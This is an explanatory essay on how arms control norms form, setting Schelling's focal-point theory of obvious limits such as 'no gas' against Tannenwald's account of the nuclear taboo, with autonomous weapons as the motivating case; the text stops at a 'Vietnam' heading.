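# How Arms Control Norms Form: Focal Points, Checkable Thresholds and the Case of Autonomous Weapons

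## Norms, focal points and thresholds: the basic ideas

Arms control norms are shared expectations about which weapons states may use in war, stockpile, test or manufacture. The best-studied norms concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. States have mostly refrained from using these weapons, and scholars disagree about why. This disagreement matters for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have been discussing in Geneva since 2014 whether to limit these systems, and anyone who drafts a limit has to guess which features of the older norms led states to follow them.

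### Norms and treaties

*Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) uses political science's standard definition of a norm: "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, breaks this into a sense of "oughtness", a defined actor and a specific action expected of that actor, and adds that a society has to share all three. Getting others to share the expectation is the hard part. In Finnemore's example, American complaints about commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

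People can feel bound by a norm they dislike, such as wearing a necktie. A norm also doesn't have to be a moral rule. E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* draws this point from the political scientist Audie Klotz. Driving on the right, for example, is a norm, though there is nothing inherently immoral about driving on the left. Much of the scholarly debate is about whether the rule against poison gas is more like this kind of convention or more like the rule against killing prisoners.

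A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states which join it. Treaties and norms often support each other, but either can exist alone. A state can join a treaty without accepting the norm behind it, as Finnemore shows with Saudi Arabia, which has signed the convention against discrimination towards women. There is also a norm against using nuclear weapons, although no treaty that the nuclear-armed states have joined bans their use outright. None of those states has used one in war since 1945. Norms can also weaken. For centuries victors kept the land they took, but over the twentieth century states stopped recognising such gains. Finnemore read Russia's seizure of Crimea as a sign that this newer norm might be shifting too.

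Arms control limits can cover use, possession, production or testing. A limit on use applies only in war, so a state can comply while keeping a full arsenal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of gas in war but left governments free to make and store it. A limit on possession requires states to give up their stocks, so a government that changes its mind has no weapons ready to use. Limits on production apply earlier, at the factory, but are difficult to apply because the same plant may also make pesticides or vaccines. Limits on testing leave existing weapons in place but make it hard for a state to trust a new design. Some of these activities are much easier for outsiders to detect than others. Seismometers can pick up a large nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a fermenter in a closed building gives off no such signal.

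### Finding a limit and keeping it

Suppose two enemies would each rather observe a shared limit than fight without one. Several limits would be acceptable to both, but the two sides rank them differently and cannot talk freely. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each side does best by matching the other's choice, and there is more than one way to match. The payoffs below come from a game in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which respondents chose heads or tails for money. Here, two limits replace heads and tails.

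| | B observes limit X | B observes limit Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A observes limit X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| **A observes limit Y** | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

A prefers X and B prefers Y, but both would rather match on either one than mismatch. Once both have settled on X, B would lose by moving to Y alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so the limit holds without outside enforcement. The only difficulty is settling on the same limit in the first place. Two players who choose at random will match only half the time, for an average payoff of 1.25 each.

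That game leaves out cheating, which is the central problem in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the dilemma through two suspects deciding whether to confess. In the arms control version, the two sides have agreed on one limit, and each decides whether to keep it. The numbers here only rank the outcomes, with 4 the best.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
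|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by cheating whether B keeps the limit (4 against 3) or cheats (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so even if both know exactly what the limit is, both cheat and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by keeping it.

Repeated dealings can help states keep to a rule. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of spy satellites, which each side leaves alone because shooting one down would invite the same in return. The threat of retaliation works only if governments care enough about the future and can tell when the other side has broken the rule.

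Fearon argues persuasively that scholars were wrong to sort international problems into one game or the other. There are nearly always many ways to write an arms treaty, and states disagree about which is best, so they must first bargain over a version. Once they agree, they are usually tempted to renege. Fearon adds that the longer states expect to live with a deal, the easier it is to enforce, but the more each can gain by holding out for better terms before signing. He also warns that small tables like the ones above are poor models of real bargaining, which involves offers, counteroffers and bluff. But the tables do show why an arms limit needs both sides to recognise the same line and then have reason to stay behind it.

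### Schelling's experiments

Schelling used puzzles to explore how enemies could recognise the same line without discussing it. He tried them on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In one, people had to meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when they also had to pick a time, nearly all said noon. In another, people named heads or tails and won a prize if their partner named the same. 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four.

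A focal point is an option that people converge on in this way, each picking it because they expect the other to find it obvious. It need not be the fairest or most convenient choice. Schelling thought that options become focal mainly because they are prominent and unique. Uniqueness matters because a conspicuous feature does not help people converge if there are several like it. Which option is focal also depends on who is choosing. Schelling suspected that his respondents favored Grand Central partly because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, whereas two people from Lagos might well have chosen the Statue of Liberty.

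The effect is weaker when interests conflict, but it survives. In the game with payoffs of $3 and $2, where heads favoured A, 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in B's position. Schelling reported that together they did substantially better than chance. But a focal point can help people coordinate while giving one side nearly all the benefit. If every A is paired with every B, they match about 58 per cent of the time. The As then average about $1.66 and the Bs about $1.25, which is what the Bs would have averaged if both sides had tossed coins.

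In a more military puzzle, participants played two commanders who each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to hold. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, there would be a battle. Most participants drew the line along the river. The 15 who did not drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a battle.

These are parlour games with a few dozen players and small stakes, and nobody had a reason to cheat after matching. They can show that people are able to coordinate without talking, but not that governments at war do so.

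### Zeros, numbers and standards of degree

One kind of limit on weapons is a zero limit, which forbids something entirely. The usual example is "no gas", which Schelling thought enemies could settle on far more easily than any version of "some gas".

A numerical threshold permits a thing up to a stated quantity. From 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union worked with one of 150 kilotons for underground nuclear tests, a kiloton being the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Numbers can be focal points too, particularly round ones. When Schelling asked people to name any sum of money, only 3 of 41 gave a figure that was not a power of ten. Negotiators do something similar with every chance to talk: after considering many formulas for contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, governments settled on a flat 1 per cent of national product. (It was also the formula that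 the United States wanted, as Schelling admits, so roundness may not deserve all the credit.)

But whether a number stands out depends on its setting. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without conferring, and most respondents divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added relevant details about family size and spending habits, most respondents chose the cruder rule of equal shares.

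A standard of degree requires a quality but leaves people to judge how much of it is enough. Examples are "appropriate" care and "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people understand and influence a weapon enough to be responsible for each attack. Lawyers often use such standards because they can cover cases that nobody foresaw when drafting them. But two honest governments can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether it complies.

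### What makes a limit checkable

A limit is checkable when other states can detect a breach with fair confidence and in time to respond. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a panel of government experts, describes verification as collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Methods include satellites, seismometers and factory inspections. The panel acknowledged that some violations, especially those involving goods with both civilian and military uses, "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit". Inspectors may never find the equipment, or they may find it but be unable to prove what it is for. Inspections must also leave a state's legitimate military and commercial secrets protected.

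Nuclear inspections show how detailed a checkable limit needs to be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these times to help decide how often to inspect. It also sets a required probability of detection, because inspectors take samples instead of weighing everything, and because a state might swap in dummy fuel or remove a little material at a time.

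A state still may not divert 7 kilograms, because the limit is zero. The number sets how large a breach inspectors must be able to find. A limit of zero can therefore be clear without being checkable.

Any method of checking can miss a breach, which leaves the honest side exposed, or raise a false alarm, which may lead that side to retaliate against a partner that complied. When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate system can produce more false alarms than correct ones. In a hypothetical ban, 2 of the 100 member states cheat, and the monitoring system flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest states. On average it will flag 1.8 cheats and 4.9 honest states, so nearly three in four accusations will be wrong. Inspectors can demand stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, but then they will usually miss more cheats. Which error is worse depends on how much a state could gain from a small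 undetected breach, a question that recurred through decades of argument over nuclear test limits.

### The main agreements and the rival explanations

The years below are when states adopted each text, signed it or opened it for signature. Some texts took effect much later. The 1974 treaty, for example, did not take effect until 1990.

| Year | Agreement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases | Bans the use of projectiles whose sole purpose is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas |
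| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their possession |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and to accept IAEA inspection |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, with no inspectorate |
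| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Limits American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, with international inspection |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear explosions of any size, once 44 named states have ratified it |

One view is that limits like these hold when the line is so obvious that each side can count on the other to see it. A rival view is that they hold because governments and their publics came to see the weapons as shameful, however useful in battle. Sceptics of both views reply that states give up weapons they do not much need, and keep their word when others can catch them cheating without too great a burden.

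## Schelling's view: limits hold where the line is obvious to both sides

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling approached limits on weapons by asking how to keep a war small. Both sides might gain by leaving certain weapons or places out of the fighting, but enemies communicate badly, an offer to negotiate can look like weakness, and each government may distrust the other's promises.

Wartime adversaries bargain through their actions, which Schelling called tacit bargaining. Troops who halt at a river show the enemy a limit that their commanders seem prepared to keep, and the enemy can accept it by halting on the other bank. Such an offer can't include detailed conditions. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling concluded that these offers have to be simple, form a pattern the enemy can recognise, and use landmarks that both sides already know. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war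 involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces long passages from the book.

A good stopping place, like any focal point, is one that each side expects the other to choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling illustrated this with a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent of something. If he drops to 50, he can plausibly refuse to go further, but if he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can plausibly refuse to retreat further, but if they stop a mile behind it, the enemy has no reason to think they will stay there.

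Even when enemies have found a limit, they are still tempted to cheat. Schelling argued that they hold back for fear that, once they have broken one limit, they may not find another in time to stop the war from widening. This fear is greatest when there is no other obvious line nearby. A government that crosses one river when there is another ten miles on can hope that the fighting will settle at the second. If there is only one river, it risks having no limit at all. A line that is easy to find because it is unique is therefore also risky to cross, provided that the other side notices the crossing.

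### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling thought that tacit limits almost have to rest on differences of kind, which separate things people already regard as distinct, rather than differences of degree, which separate more of something from less. His leading case was gas in the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, which a complete ban avoided. The belligerents might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning. Two governments guessing at random among those four rules would choose the same one a quarter of the time, and they would still have to settle what counted as defence or as a warning. Schelling admitted that some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides than a complete ban, but he thought "no gas" had the advantage because failing to choose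 the same rule at the first attempt might ruin the chance of any limit.

He did not give the credit to the Geneva Protocol. In the passages that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling describes the treaty as an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose, each knowing that the other could retaliate in kind. (Historians have other explanations for why gas stayed out of that war, including the state of each army's preparations.)

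The Korean War gave Schelling a wider range of examples. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, the border with China, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The other side did not attack American ships at sea, American bases in Japan or the vital port of Pusan. Schelling recalled in his 2005 Nobel lecture that Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria to bomb American targets even touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way, so that the raids would count as coming from Korea. On the ground, the 38th parallel was only a line on a map, but it was a strong candidate for a stopping place because it was on everybody's map.

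Some of these distinctions make little sense in purely military terms. The United States supplied equipment to the French in Indochina but sent no troops, although, as Schelling pointed out, an economist could argue that equipment and soldiers are interchangeable resources. He thought the other side could still recognise sending no troops as a limit, whereas it could not have recognised a promise to send only a moderate number of infantry.

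Korea fits the theory well, but Schelling was explaining restraints that had already held. He produced no records of officials choosing these lines because they were obvious, and the United States had other reasons for caution, including fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union. He acknowledged that the fact that Korea stayed limited and gas went unused was better evidence that limited war was possible than anything in his argument. The argument did give a better idea of where to look for the limits.

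Schelling's case for simple lines is stronger for restraint during a war than for rules that diplomats spend years drafting. He accepted that negotiators with plenty of time and legal help could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, or written a detailed rule for "some gas". His case still has some force for negotiated rules, because soldiers may have to apply them later, when their governments are no longer speaking.

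### Why a small nuclear weapon matters as much as a large one

By the end of the 1950s, American engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some planners concluded that such weapons were just another form of artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling accepted much of what they said about the weapons' effects but rejected their conclusion. He argued that limits in war depend on what each side expects of the other, and that physical effects are only one influence on those expectations. For a Western army, for example, crossing the border from Iran into the Soviet Union would have changed the whole character of a war, even though the land a hundred miles north of the border was much like the land a hundred miles south of it.

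The variety of nuclear weapons made the problem worse. Once engineers could make them in almost any size and deliver them in almost any way, no particular size or use stood out as a place to stop. *Arms and Influence* illustrates this with a series of questions, reproduced by Isegoria. If ten weapons are acceptable, why not eleven? If a commander may use them only in a desperate situation, how desperate must it be? If he may destroy one especially important bridge, won't the next target seem almost as important?

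Schelling proposed a test of this in which several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that few or no others would match anyone who wrote a complicated limit, but he did not report trying the test. Players may also write "no limits at all", which is as simple as "no nuclear weapons". On his account, the first small use is so dangerous because, once "no nuclear weapons" fails, the nearest equally obvious answer is "no limits at all".

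It also follows that the first use of nuclear weapons could do lasting damage to the limit even if it achieved little on the battlefield. Schelling doubted that a government could use nuclear weapons in one war and then count on both sides to abstain in the next. He added that at the moment of first use, the two sides would be fighting over both the original dispute and the rules for every later nuclear war, and he thought the rules might well matter more.

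Opponents of the neutron bomb later used similar reasoning. The bomb was a small nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, with comparatively little damage to buildings. Opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed less terrible, and that using it would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling called this argument valid but left open whether it should have decided the matter.

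In Schelling's reasoning, the limit does not have to be a moral rule, just as driving on the right is not one. He explained how a government that wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons might erode the distinction, for instance by using nuclear explosives to move earth in construction projects. He thought a government that wanted to keep the distinction would do better to agree to suspend nuclear tests.

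Schelling's own advice in a crisis is harder to reconcile with this view. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo that Schelling wrote in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin, and that President Kennedy read. It recommended that the United States, if it used nuclear weapons at all, use them selectively to frighten Soviet leaders into backing down, with the number and choice of targets serving as a message. Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, criticised the idea in a 1983 interview. He said that if the Americans used 3 weapons, the Soviets might use 6, the Americans would answer with 12, and eventually somebody would decide to strike first with everything.

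Nitze's objection is close to Schelling's own case against "some nuclears". The plan could work only if Soviet leaders read three explosions as an offer to stop at about three, and Schelling had argued the year before that no such number stands out. The memo doesn't refute Schelling's theory, which if anything explains why the plan was so risky. But it shows that even Schelling would consider crossing the nuclear line when the alternative was losing Berlin.

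### What ambiguity might cost

An ambiguous limit could collapse even if both sides obey it. Suppose that each time two states meet, such as in a patrol or air raid, there is a 10 per cent chance that one side misreads a lawful act as a breach. If a single misreading ends the restraint, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one encounter but only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving 20.

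If a clearer limit cuts the chance of a misreading to 1 per cent, the probability that restraint survives 20 encounters is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. The chance that the limit has collapsed passes 50 per cent at the seventh encounter if it is ambiguous, and at the sixty-ninth if it is clear.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also treats every encounter as independent, when misreadings probably cluster during a crisis. Its harshest assumption is that a single misreading ends the restraint, since governments can ask for an explanation, wait for better intelligence or let an incident pass. If only one misreading in five ended the restraint, the ambiguous limit would survive 20 encounters about 67 per cent of the time. Good communication can therefore make up for much of the ambiguity, but Schelling was writing about enemies who communicated very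 little.

The model leaves out deliberate cheating as well. And even under a zero limit, a frightened soldier may mistake smoke for gas.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Another of Schelling's informal puzzles shows how people trying to coordinate are drawn to a unique option. When he asked people to pick any positive number, they tended to choose numbers such as 1, 3, 7, 13 and 100. When they had to pick the same number as everyone else, about two-fifths chose 1, which stands out as the smallest positive whole number.

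Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) later tested Schelling's idea more carefully in *The Nature of Salience* and a companion paper, *Focal points in pure coordination games*. Both papers studied games in which the players have no reason to prefer one match over another. Prominent labels worked well for coordinating in these games, as Schelling had expected.

Almost any arms limit will suit one side better than the other. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested the effect of such a difference by varying only whether two players' payoffs were equal. They asked participants to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student, with each player having to go to one of two skyscrapers in the city (web appendix). When both players earned the same wherever they met, the buildings' names usually helped them choose the same one. When the payoffs differed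 even minutely, the names helped much less, and players often chose different buildings.

This is surprising, because each player loses far more by missing his partner than he could gain by meeting at his favourite building. Suppose that meeting at one tower pays A $101 and B $100, meeting at the other pays A $100 and B $101, and both get nothing if they miss each other. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead about what the other will do. A might expect B to head for B's favourite and go there to meet him, while B, thinking the same way, goes to A's favourite, so they miss each other.

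People can sometimes coordinate despite conflicting interests. In one of Schelling's games, three players holding the letters A, B and C each wrote the letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Alphabetical order favoured A, yet 9 of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC. A random trio would therefore have agreed on it about 55 per cent of the time, whereas three people choosing orders at random would match on average once in 36 attempts. Schelling's sample was small and informal, so the experiments of 2008 deserve more weight. But the two results are compatible if people can coordinate on a deeply familiar convention despite a conflict of interest that would stop them coordinating on a merely prominent label.

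In another experiment, from 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play a game modelled on climate negotiations. The players could avoid a shared disaster if their combined contributions reached a threshold. They cooperated when they knew the threshold, but cooperation broke down when it was uncertain.

Uncertainty about a threshold can turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, as an invented example shows. Ten players can each pay $10 into a common fund, and everyone loses $50 if the fund falls short of a threshold. When the threshold is known to be $100 and the other nine have paid, the last player's $10 saves him $50, so he pays. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 to $150. His $10 reduces the chance of a shortfall by at most 10 percentage points, which is worth $5 to him, so he keeps his money. The others reason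 the same way, so nobody pays and each loses $50. If all had paid, the expected cost to each would have been $35, which is the $10 payment plus $25 for the 50% chance of losing $50.

For weapons, the nearest equivalent to the game's threshold is the unknown amount of gas, or number of small nuclear explosions, that would set off an uncontrolled war. Each side may persuade itself that one more shell will make little difference, which supports Schelling's preference for a limit of zero. But unlike the point at which disaster strikes in the game, an arms limit is a rule that governments choose, so they can make it clear without knowing where the real danger begins.

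Like Schelling's parlour games, these experiments are weak evidence about how governments behave in war. In the skyscraper game, the partner was imaginary. Governments have years to signal their intentions and can learn from earlier crises. They are also divided internally, so a line that seems obvious to a foreign minister may not be obvious to an artillery officer.

### Are obvious lines made by history?

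The main objection to Schelling is that a line may look obvious only because people have spent decades making it so. Chemical weapons range from irritants to nerve agents, and ordinary bombs can also burn and suffocate, so there is no chemical reason to draw the line between the two groups. "No gas" was just as simple a rule in 1915, but its simplicity did not stop German troops from releasing chlorine at Ypres and beginning three years of gas warfare.

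Schelling accepted much of this from the start. He knew that prominence depends on who is choosing, and he called tradition the essence of limits in war. He observed that nobody expects armies to give up bows and arrows, because there is a tradition of using them. By 1960 there was a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, which set them apart more than their physical effects did. Crawford and colleagues also note that he counted precedent and shared history among the sources of focal points.

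Schelling had some evidence that a precedent can work even when it has no special merit. In one of his games, two players had to choose the same letter from a list of five, with a different prize for each letter. One player proposed R, his own best letter, and the organiser then cut off communication before the other could answer. Five of the eight people who had proposed R chose it, as did eight of the nine who had heard the proposal. The proposal was one-sided and nobody had accepted it, but it was the only one anyone had made. He saw the same thing in business after the Second World War, when several Middle Eastern oil agreements quickly converged on an equal split of the proceeds.

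On this view, restraint grows stronger the longer it lasts. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used an atomic weapon against another for "nineteen peril-filled years". Schelling commented in *Arms and Influence*, as quoted by Isegoria, that the nineteen years were themselves part of the reason for restraint. He also thought that if Washington had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without a military need, to prevent a precedent of non-use.

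By 2005 Schelling was less sure that a broken tradition would stay broken. In his Nobel lecture that year, he left open what would have happened if a president had used nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam. The horror might have renewed the inhibition with even greater force, or the weapons might have come to seem effective and acceptable.

Schelling's reply to the objection explains well why a limit lasts once states have observed it for a while, but it is much less useful for predicting which limit they will adopt in the first place. It can also easily become circular, if the only proof that a line was obvious is that states kept to it. A researcher could avoid this by running Schelling's exercise with the written limits before a war and seeing whether people's answers converge. The result would not explain how the winning answer came to seem natural. Campaigners, lawyers and governments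 all try to shape what people regard as a single kind of weapon, and some of them appeal to shame and disgust much more than to simplicity.

"Meaningful human control" might therefore work as a limit, although a strict reading of Schelling would rule it out. The phrase describes a matter of degree, which counts against it, but states could in principle give it a settled meaning through years of similar practice. They would need to be able to see one another's practice and recognise it as the same.

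## The stigma view: the case of nuclear non-use

In August 1945 hardly any American leader saw the line between nuclear weapons and other bombs that Schelling found obvious fifteen years later. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that people created the line by coming to regard nuclear weapons as abhorrent, and that this stigma is partly why no state has used one in war since 1945.

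She starts from cases of non-use that fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either a monopoly of nuclear weapons or an overwhelming lead. It later lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, against opponents without nuclear weapons. Nuclear arsenals also did not always deter weaker states. China attacked American troops in Korea, and Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands in 1982, perhaps because they expected the other side not to use nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald make a similar argument about poison gas in *Norms and Deterrence*.

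Tannenwald argues that stigma made nuclear use less likely and that nobody can explain the whole record of non-use without it. She does not claim that it explains most of the restraint.

Tannenwald uses "taboo" to mean the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not the mere fact that states have not done so. In the strict sense, a taboo is a norm so strong that people find breaking it unthinkable and do not weigh the consequences. The nuclear norm is weaker than that, because states that hold it still build the weapons and rehearse using them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called their use generally unlawful but could not decide whether that held for a state fighting for its survival.

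### How the stigma grew

About 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima, so an atomic attack seemed like a continuation of the existing bombing. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces how this view changed.

President Truman was uneasy early on. The day after the attack on Nagasaki he halted further atomic bombings, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission and kept the decision to use them for the president. (The rule later loosened. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* notes that President Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons in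 an emergency if they could not reach him.)

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. American officials had helped draft the phrase, but grouping the bomb with chemical weapons was awkward for the US Army. After Hiroshima, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, had played down reports of radiation sickness, apparently because he feared that people would compare the bomb with poison gas.

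Protesters persuaded the public to accept that comparison. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, a movement against nuclear weapons spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Radioactive strontium from the tests had already turned up in milk products and animal bones. Scientists and peace groups publicised the danger, and people began to think of the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing.

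Soviet diplomats also campaigned for a ban on use, but their motives were self-interested. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and would have lost less by giving up nuclear weapons. A communist-led peace council started the Stockholm petition of 1950, which 500 million people signed. Tannenwald accepts that this was power politics but argues that American leaders could have dismissed it as propaganda if Western protesters and developing countries had not been asking for much the same thing. That seems right, and it means that governments can strengthen a norm even when they promote it cynically.

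As Schelling had argued, habit then strengthened the norm, whatever the original reasons for restraint. Tannenwald also allows for luck, suspecting that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

### Advocates, tipping points and habits

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out a general model of such changes in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A new norm begins when advocates, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. The norm reaches a tipping point if enough governments agree, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at very roughly a third of all states, including those without which the norm would be pointless. Other governments then join quickly, often to look respectable. Finally, officials internalise the norm and follow it without thinking about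 it. The campaign against landmines fits this model well. About 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and about twice as many signed one that December.

The nuclear case fits less well. In November 1961 the UN General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons a crime against mankind by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. Well over a third of the members voted in favour, but the United States, Britain and France voted against. The Soviet Union voted in favour less than a month after testing the largest bomb ever exploded. American officials still internalised part of the rule, increasingly behaving as though using the weapons first was out of the question, even as their government kept voting against it.

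### Constraint and identity

Tannenwald distinguishes two effects of norms. A norm can constrain people from doing something they would otherwise like to do, and it can shape how they see themselves. The norm against eating beef can have both effects. A guest may skip the beef to avoid offending Hindu hosts, while the hosts may not think of beef as food at all.

A president may feel the norm only as a constraint, and count public outrage as one reason against a nuclear strike. But a president who has absorbed the norm more deeply thinks that a civilised country does not use nuclear weapons, and may never consider using them.

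The difference matters most when the stakes rise. Suppose a leader values the military gain from a nuclear strike at 60, and weighs against it the risk of a wider war at 40 and the disgrace at 30. He holds back because the gain is less than the combined 70, but he would strike if it rose to 80. A real stigma can therefore be outweighed if the gain is large enough. A larger gain would not change the decision of a leader who never considers the option.

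To find out which considerations mattered, Tannenwald studied minutes, memos and memoirs and interviewed officials. If stigma played a part, she would expect officials to mention a taboo or say that using the weapons was simply wrong, rather than discuss only such matters as targets, stockpiles and escalation. Several officials hated the taboo and complained about it in secret meetings, where they had little reason to invent it. Their complaints are stronger evidence than the recollections of retired officials, who like to seem scrupulous.

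### Korea under Truman

By the end of 1950 Chinese troops had entered the Korean War and threatened the American-led forces with defeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, had practical objections to using atomic bombs. The United States had too few to spare from the defence of Europe, Korea seemed to offer few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide the battle would be less of a deterrent afterwards. These reasons alone might have been enough to prevent the bomb's use.

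The files also show concern about world opinion. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that the world saw the bomb as a "peculiar monster" and that using it would seriously harm the United States even if it achieved no more on the battlefield than ordinary bombs. When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. Officials from poorer countries suggested that Americans would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

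Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people and could not order a third world war. Moral horror and fear of escalation are hard to separate in this account. Nuclear use was also not unthinkable. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside Korea.

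Lack of preparation is another possible explanation. Researchers working with the army reported in March 1951 that American forces had many large targets but were not ready for nuclear warfare on the battlefield. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed the planning. This is plausible, but it makes her theory difficult to refute, because both unready forces and restraint by ready forces would count as evidence of a taboo.

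### Eisenhower and Dulles fight the taboo

Eisenhower became president in January 1953, wanting to end the Korean stalemate. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 and now included smaller battlefield weapons. His National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. In February his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviets had managed to set nuclear weapons apart and urged the government to break down this "false distinction". On 31 March he and Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", a remark the government kept partly secret until 1996.

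The minutes record Eisenhower trying to persuade his own advisers in private, where he had no reason to talk tough to frighten China. They are therefore excellent evidence that American leaders felt a stigma, but much weaker evidence that it stopped them. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then atomic weapons to kill them in the open. China accepted terms a few weeks later, and nobody can know whether Eisenhower would have gone through with the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo kept American leaders from resorting to the bomb casually and so gained time.

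The administration then tried to make nuclear weapons ordinary. In October 1953, its policy paper NSC 162/2 instructed the armed forces to treat them "as available for use as other munitions". NATO adopted plans for their early use in December 1954. Dulles argued in public that smaller weapons need not cause vast destruction, while his colleagues tried to calm public fears of fallout.

The Eisenhower administration failed to make nuclear weapons acceptable. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not yet ready for their use in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany had been. The following year Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his nuclear policy. Some of this opposition was self-interest, since West Europeans expected any nuclear war to happen on their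 territory. By the late 1950s Soviet weapons also began to threaten the United States, so fear of retaliation explains more of the restraint from then on. But Dulles had been complaining about the taboo since 1953, when American leaders worried much less about Soviet retaliation.

### Vietnam

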